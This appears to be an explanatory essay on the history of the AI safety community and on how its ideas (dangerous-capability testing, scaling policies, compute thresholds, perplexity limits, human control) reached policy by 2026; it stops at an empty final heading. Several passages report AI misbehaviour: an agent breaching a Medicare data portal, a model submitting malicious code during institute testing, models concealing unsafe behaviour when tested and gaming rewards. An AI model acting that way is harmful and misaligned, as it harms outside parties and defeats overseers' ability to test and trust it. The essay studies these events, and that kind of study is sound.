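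The AI safety community grew after 2014. A timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes the creation of the Future of Life Institute in May 2014 and the publication of Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* that July. In January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. More than 8,000 people signed the resulting open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. A second meeting took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the molecular biologists had met in 1975, and several thousand AI researchers signed its list of principles.

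Much of the money for AI safety research came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation or a career will do the most good. Open Philanthropy was the main donor. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried added a large fund, which collapsed with his exchange that November.

The community was still small. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on catastrophic risks from AI. Using a looser test, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026) counted 1,233 people with at least two papers on safety and none on ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. As late as 2021 the field had no conference of its own, although *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) notes that the big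 AI conferences regularly held workshops on it.

ChatGPT appeared 22 years after MIRI was founded, a much longer lead than Paul Berg's committee had in 1974. The AI researchers produced few rules in that time. Nobody enforced the 2017 principles, and the laws and government institutes came from 2023 on. Belfield credits "the AI community" with earlier successes, such as getting autonomous weapons onto the agenda of a UN arms convention, but uses the term for a much wider group than the safety researchers, including campaigners and critics of biased software.

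### A capable system with the wrong goal

Early AI safety researchers mainly feared that a system more capable than people would pursue a goal its makers had not intended, and that its makers would be unable to stop it. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces this fear to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, engineers tell a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as it can. It can make more paperclips with more metal and energy, and none if somebody switches it off, so it has reasons to gather resources and prevent interference even though it has nothing against people. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons. Researchers therefore wanted to solve "alignment", the problem of giving a system the right goals, before anyone built a powerful one.

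In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by six researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned some concerns about AI safety into problems that an ordinary computer scientist could study. It uses the example of a cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it may stop looking. It may also knock over a vase in its way, because nobody told it that vases matter. The other problems were how to supervise a system when people cannot check everything it does, how to let it try new things without causing damage, and how to keep it reliable in situations unlike its training.

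Wang points out that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* also put safety first, but framed it differently, as independent audits and protection from harms such as discrimination. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, which includes any work that aims to reduce harm from AI. They find that it conflicts with how many safety researchers talk, because those researchers tend to describe their goal in terms of future catastrophes.

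### Whether Haas would have called it an epistemic community

A 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describes an "AI safety epistemic community" and examines four activities through which its members spread and develop their ideas. Princeton CITP, a research centre where Ahmed presented the work, lists these as career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might meet the ideas on a forum, take career advice from a charity that shares them, and then enter an essay competition paid for by the charity's donors. A typical competition offered $25,000 for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, and AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, announced the winners in 2024.

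The study appeared in an issue of the journal *First Monday* about AI and power, whose editors were critical of industry's influence on the field. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes them as saying that a small cohort of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own publications. Ahmed and colleagues identified the community by its ideas and habits, which avoids circularity. But they define an epistemic community by shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and leave out two of Haas's criteria, shared causal beliefs and a common policy aim.

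The values are the easiest of Haas's four elements to find. Members thought preventing a catastrophe from AI was among the most important things anyone could do, and many took this view from effective altruism or longtermism, the view that what happens in the far future matters enormously. *Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing these beliefs to eugenics. The argument about misaligned machines could be right whatever its origins, but those origins may help explain which harms the community noticed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call it an oversimplification to treat every safety researcher as a committed longtermist.

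Early AI safety researchers shared only some causal beliefs. They agreed that a badly chosen goal could lead to disaster, but Yudkowsky came to expect that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone, whereas Bostrom thought the outcome could be very good or very bad. Yudkowsky's view suggests not building such systems, while Bostrom's suggests doing safety research before building them.

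Standards of evidence were the weakest element. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed the limits of their results but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample was a small pilot coded by one person, but the statistical upper limit on the share of papers citing such checks is about 28%, so independent checking is unlikely to be common.

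On policy, most AI safety researchers before 2023 wanted more research and more researchers, much as climate scientists did in 1979. By Haas's strict definition, neither group was yet a complete epistemic community.

### The split with AI ethics

AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination, lack of accountability and other harms from systems already in use, had a different account of what goes wrong. As Roytburg and Miller summarise it, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame institutions that build old injustices into software and ask whose interests the objective serves.

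Ethics researchers often complain that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that a demand for "justice" gives them little to implement when they train a model.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split by collecting 6,442 papers on either subject and linking authors who had written together. By their count, 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side, and 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two sides. The first result is partly a product of the method, because the papers that link authors also determine their labels. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts toward labeling both of them as safety researchers.

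The researchers also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, only slightly more than the 52.9% they found after shuffling the field labels at random. In their more convincing test, 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% under random labels. This gap is real but moderate, and the study leaves out journals and preprints.

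Researchers in the two fields share many concerns but seldom write papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped 3,550 papers, found that both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and recommended joint work on such problems. This work would not require either side to accept the other's philosophy. The split still hurt the early safety community's efforts to gain influence, because politicians heard two sets of experts disagree about what "safety" meant. It also left that community with little to offer on discrimination or on who should decide how people use AI.

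### Insularity and the members' replies

Many academics kept their distance from AI safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most of them considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

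The article describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, funders, friends and partners are often the same people. Critics think this lets a few ideas dominate. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the established conferences. Other researchers compare studies of AI "scheming" to the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which committed scientists read too much into what the animals did.

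Members reply that they can't wait for journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. On the community's forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, researchers can get detailed criticism within days. For nearly a decade, hardly anyone else wanted to work on AI safety, so the group was bound to be close-knit.

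These are good reasons to publish quickly but weaker reasons to leave results unchecked, because outsiders can replicate a study once it is online. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The arms control seminars around Boston were just as close-knit, and their members also took a narrow view of what counted as a solution.

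### Grace's six features, eleven years later

Grace studied the 1975 Asilomar conference while working for MIRI, partly to find out whether AI safety was unrealistically ambitious. She asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell what made such work look unpromising, and took six features from his answer. If Asilomar had shared those features, its success would have been encouraging for AI safety.

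| Feature | Grace's judgement in 2015 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | AI risk is probably more novel | Still holds |
| Scientific concern | Leading scientists gave Asilomar more support | No longer holds |
| Complexity of the prediction | Neither case is clearly simpler | Still holds for the worst scenarios |
| Specificity of the solution | Hard to compare | More AI safety work is useful in any case |
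| Feedback | Neither case offers much | Better for AI, with a serious gap |
| Lead time | Asilomar dealt with immediate risks, AI safety with risks over fifteen years off | No longer holds |

On novelty, Grace pointed out that biologists already knew about mutant germs and invasive species, whereas nobody had experience of being governed by machines, and that is still true.

Concern among scientists is the feature that has changed most since 2015, when Grace wrote that AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and said he wanted to speak more freely about the danger (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*). Grace later surveyed 2,778 people who had written AI papers, and AI Impacts published the results in January 2024. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and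 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Other experts see little hard evidence for such a risk. But Asilomar had eminent dissenters too, including James Watson, so AI and Asilomar are now quite alike in this respect.

Feedback has improved because researchers now have capable systems to study. They can give a model a chance to deceive them and see what it does. Navaie describes a gap in this feedback, since a model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing and a good result could come from that concealment. Roy Curtiss did not have this problem with *E. coli*, which does not behave better when it is watched. Capable systems have also made specificity harder to judge, because training a model on human judgements began partly as alignment research and turned out to make chatbots more useful.

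Grace thought lead time was the greatest difference between the biologists and AI safety researchers. David Baltimore told her that the biologists had spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were already busy. Many safety researchers now expect the critical systems within a decade, so they have less time to prepare than they expected, and their position is closer to Berg's.

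### The argument over analogies

Some members of the community compare themselves to the arms control experts. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* and calls the scientists and strategists it describes similar in many ways to effective altruists. In 2019 Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral fellow in law at Copenhagen, used the nuclear case to argue that organised experts can start arms control for military AI, and that shared norms can slow the spread of weapons. He was less hopeful about promises of "meaningful human control", because complex military systems will have accidents whatever the rules are. Belfield mentions doubts that experts on military AI are as coherent as the group behind the ABM Treaty, although the arms controllers themselves disagreed badly about missile defence.

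The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025) argues that nuclear policy experts already understand problems such as arms races and shrinking decision times. AMC Insights (2026) instead uses the treaty on cluster munitions as its precedent, which willing states negotiated without waiting for the major military powers, and suggests the same approach for autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would not bind the countries with the most advanced systems, at least at first.

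*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that no single precedent fits. Which one is most useful depends on how AI develops. If dangerous systems need scarce equipment that inspectors can monitor, the nuclear model may work. If anyone can build them cheaply, genetic engineering is a closer match, and if the risks are small, open standards like the Internet's would be enough. Encryption is a warning because the US government tried and failed to restrict exports of strong encryption. Software is easy to copy, and free-speech law protected much of it. A government that tried to recall an AI model after its developer had published it would face the same difficulty.

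*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and concluded that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives researchers a vocabulary, shows what to avoid, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous atomic work to an international agency.

The warnings are probably the most valuable of these. For example, Hatz cites Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos despite extreme security, so a laboratory cannot count on keeping a long lead and doing its safety work at the end. Borrowing the vocabulary requires more care. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's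 AI projects. The original theory largely left out allies, and anyone who borrows it may overlook them too.

### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and the NIH paid for most of the early research on recombinant DNA. Private companies build the leading AI systems with private money, so no agency can impose safety rules just by attaching them to a grant. The same problem has begun to appear in solar geoengineering with the private company Stardust, but on a far smaller scale.

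Berg's committee also needed only a couple of sentences to describe the experiments it wanted to stop. AI researchers cannot describe dangerous training runs this way, because nobody can confidently predict whether training a new commercial model will also give it a dangerous ability. A halt therefore has to cover a broad class of training, including much that would have been harmless, and developers lose much more than the seven months that the biologists gave up.

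The speed of AI development makes this worse. Hatz lists speed among the differences that the 43 works raise most often, and adds that the most relevant analogy may change faster than scholars can write about it. By contrast, diplomats negotiated the ABM Treaty over two and a half years, and the missiles were still recognisably the same at the end.

Of these differences, experts disagree most about verification. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, which no satellite can see. Mauricio Baker, whom Hatz cites, thinks inspectors could still verify compliance by focusing on the specialised chips that training requires. Transformer put the requirement for a leading model in 2025 at more than 100,000 of these chips. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and counting them does not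 reveal what they are computing. Missiles with multiple warheads posed a similar problem for the arms control agreements of 1972.

The early safety researchers also did not know what kind of machine they were preparing for. Many of them reasoned about idealised agents that pursue a fixed goal. Companies instead built systems that learned to predict text, then trained them to be helpful. Some of the old arguments still applied, particularly those about rewards that a system can game, but others had assumed too much about how the system would be designed. By contrast, Schelling knew what a missile was, and Revelle knew what carbon dioxide does to infrared radiation, so Drexler is again the nearest match.

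### Safety researchers who founded AI companies

Sam Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico meeting. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the writings that convinced others that AI might doom humanity also inspired Altman. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and took a seat on its board. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, intending to emphasize safety more.

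Early AI safety researchers overlapped closely with the research community. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors. John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic. A fourth author, Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI, started an independent research centre, and later became head of safety at the American government's centre for AI standards.

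The biologists who went into business did so after they had called for caution, and for ordinary commercial reasons. AI founders saw the danger itself as a reason to start a company. They reasoned that if somebody was going to build these systems anyway, it should be people who took the risk seriously. Many physicists had joined the Manhattan Project for a similar reason, fearing that Germany would get the bomb first.

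Defenders of this choice say it gave safety researchers access to the systems that matter. Universities cannot afford to train a leading model, and many academics feel their work is less relevant without one. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that researchers there had been able to do work with no commercial use, although he suspected this had become harder. Insiders also have some power over their employers, because skilled researchers are scarce. Belfield's best example is Google, which in 2018 decided not to renew a contract for military AI after some 3,000 employees objected.

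Critics reply that the companies changed the researchers more than the reverse. From about 2022, as competition grew, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee said that reviewers from the policy, communications and legal departments worried mostly about how a paper would look, so people avoided projects they might never get cleared. A former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. McNamara thinks AI's experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

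Groups outside the companies are not entirely separate either. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, came from AI companies, and other staff came from organisations linked to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which still published the criticism. Transformer's interviewees generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith.

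There is fairly good evidence that companies control what their safety researchers publish, though some of it comes from anonymous sources. It is harder to show that working for a company changed what the researchers believe. Founders who warned about extinction before they had a product continued to do so afterwards. Critics call this "safety-washing" because a warning can also advertise how powerful the product is. The founders' statements alone are not enough to determine whether the critics are right.

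The greater harm may have been to the field's original aim. OpenAI trained the first GPT language model in 2018, and each new company founded with good intentions also gave the others a rival. Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and investment in safety can even raise the risk by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner. Google and others might have reached the same point a few years later without OpenAI, so nobody can say how much time was lost. In the earlier communities, neither Berg nor Revelle helped to speed up the activity he was worried about, which was genetic experiments for Berg and the burning of coal for Revelle.

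## Which early AI safety ideas reached law and policy by 2026

Four early ideas from AI safety researchers became rules or official aims between 2023 and 2026: testing models for dangerous abilities, having companies commit to safeguards in advance, using the amount of training computation to decide which models governments should regulate, and keeping humans in control. Governments mostly ignored these ideas until ChatGPT was released. The United States and Britain then took them up quickly, but both backed away from them within two years.

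### From the open letters to the withdrawn models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Within six months, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI and the British government had held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

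In February 2025, France hosted a summit in the same series, now called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." President Trump had already revoked Biden's order. Rachovitsa recounts in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement and removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests several possible causes of governments' reduced interest in AI safety, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI.

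In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), put some of the blame on people who had warned about AI. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. Those voices may have made the reversal easier, but a change of president is enough to explain most of it in the United States.

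The US government intervened much more forcefully in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were off the market for about twenty days, and the government then restricted OpenAI's models too (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, 2026). Also in June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Public anger about it therefore cannot have caused the June withdrawal.

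AI companies' own staff also asked for help to slow down. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. Later that month, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

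### Testing models for dangerous abilities

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments measure for themselves what AI systems can do. It came out more than a year before ChatGPT. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, later tested an early version of GPT-4 to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at several AI companies and research groups, explained how such tests could inform decisions about training and releasing a model.

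Britain opened its AI Safety Institute that November. Rachovitsa calls it the world's first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced models and counts seven later ones, including one in the United States. The movement of people into government is as easy to trace here as in the arms control case. Christiano went to the American institute, and Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British one.

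The British and American institutes had no legal right to inspect models, so they had to rely on agreements with the companies. Rachovitsa writes that both concentrated on security risks after they were renamed. Testing can also go wrong, as it did in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project while the British institute was testing it with internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's own report, says that no harm resulted, but this was the kind of escape from a laboratory that Paul Berg's colleagues had worried about.

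The testing team at Christiano's centre became METR. In autumn 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the removed details could help other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check much of the assessment.

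### Safety frameworks that companies write

In September 2023 the Alignment Research Center's testing team promoted "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first one that month. In such a policy, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, describes how it will test for them, and commits to having certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help somebody make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect the model from theft and block requests for such help before releasing it. Anthropic loosely based its safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which resemble the containment levels of the 1976 recombinant DNA rules.

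Sixteen companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, introduced a less strict one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Encode, an advocacy group founded by young people, co-sponsored both bills.

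SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

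The laws made the frameworks compulsory but let the companies decide much of what they contain. A rule that developers must keep their commitments therefore does little to constrain a developer whose commitments are weak. Audits can more easily reveal that a developer broke a commitment than that the commitment was too weak.

Congress could still override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states mostly free to go further, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A 2025 attempt would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal ones.

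### The compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, mentioned 10²⁶ operations as an example. Its authors included Leung, Whittlestone and staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Three months later, Biden's order used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government. The order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* cites this lower threshold as one of the few specific parts of the order.

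The match suggests influence, but 10²⁶ could also have been chosen independently. Training GPT-4 had probably taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so anybody looking for the next power of ten that exempted every existing model would have arrived at 10²⁶. SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept this threshold after Trump revoked the executive order it came from.

When European negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, they set a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. A model above that level counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must test it, manage its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission explained that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold therefore reflected which models were largest in 2023, not a finding that danger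 begins at that level.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. A company can calculate this before training starts, so regulators don't have to wait for a finished model and argue about what it can do. This is the method's main attraction.

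The weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the amount needed had halved about every eight months. The table extends that trend beyond 2023. The costs assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour throughout.

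| Date | Operations needed to match a 10²⁵ model of December 2023 | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10 × 10²⁴ | $14 million |
| December 2024 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.9 million |
| December 2025 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million |
| December 2026 | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | $0.6 million |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with about a twenty-third of the computation, far below the threshold. The study's range of 5 to 14 months per halving is wide, so the reduction could be anywhere from 6-fold to nearly 150-fold. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further. A small model can also learn from a large model's outputs, and a finished model can often do better with more computing time per question, which a limit on training does not count.

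Besides becoming too narrow, the threshold becomes too broad as companies spend more on training, because it then covers models that are no longer unusual. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it, so officials can correct both problems if they keep up with developments.

### Perplexity as an alternative

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, which would take account of such gains. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone.

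OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own source code for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rises from 37% at 0.99 to 50% at 0.69.

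Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems and behaving well.

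A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objected that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. He added that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

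Comparing losses between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this if everyone used the same text.

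Alongside loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they depend on tests, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being tested. There is a good case for using both kinds of measurement, because a company can distort its loss figures and a model might distort its own test results. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", and the disagreement is mostly about how much weight perplexity should get.

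*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee who argues that even an imperfect limit based on pretraining scores might improve on counting computation, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. It also notes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score could therefore have missed most of the progress in between.

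### Anthropic's delay and the 1974 moratorium

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

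Every laboratory observed the biologists' 1974 moratorium for seven months, whereas Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The moratorium worked by stopping the experiments that people feared, which a delay by one developer cannot do while its rivals keep training.

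The waiting period may do more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their estimate is not independent. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

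In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents these actions as first steps and asks for a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland wants a complete pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

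### Human control as an official aim

The aim of keeping AI under human control goes back to Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, and the 2017 Asilomar principles said that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It uses the safety community's vocabulary, mentioning "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". According to CSIS, delegates also resolved to define a set of decisions that nobody should hand to an AI system.

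On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would also cover disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact was still a proposal in December. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

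American and Chinese leaders used similar words that month in Shenzhen. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

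AI safety researchers can claim less credit for the military part. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had been demanding "meaningful human control" since 2013, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control is also vague enough that a government can easily endorse it without saying who must be able to stop which system, or how anyone would check.

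### How much credit the community deserves

ChatGPT would probably have led to new rules even without the AI safety community. China issued rules for generative AI in the summer of 2023, dealing mainly with content, training data and registration. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that draft had no special duties for general-purpose models. These comparisons suggest that the safety community had most influence on the form of Western rules, especially the compute thresholds and the tests for catastrophic misuse, although China's politics are too different for a close comparison.

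The officials already wanted advice, which fits Olga Löblová's account of expert influence. According to Fortune (2026), Washington policymakers had been pressing for AI regulation in various forms since ChatGPT appeared. But many of the researchers' proposals failed. No government adopted the six-month pause, and Congress created no licensing agency, though OpenAI's chief executive had suggested one in 2023. The strictest parts of SB 1047 were lost with the veto.

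National security explains much of what survived the 2025 reversal. The institutes kept testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the government used a security law to withdraw Anthropic's models in 2026. Companies' interests help explain the state laws, because the largest developers had already written frameworks and could comply easily. As with the ABM Treaty, the experts' ideas got furthest where governments or companies had their own reasons to accept them.

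### Whether the early framing crowded out other harms

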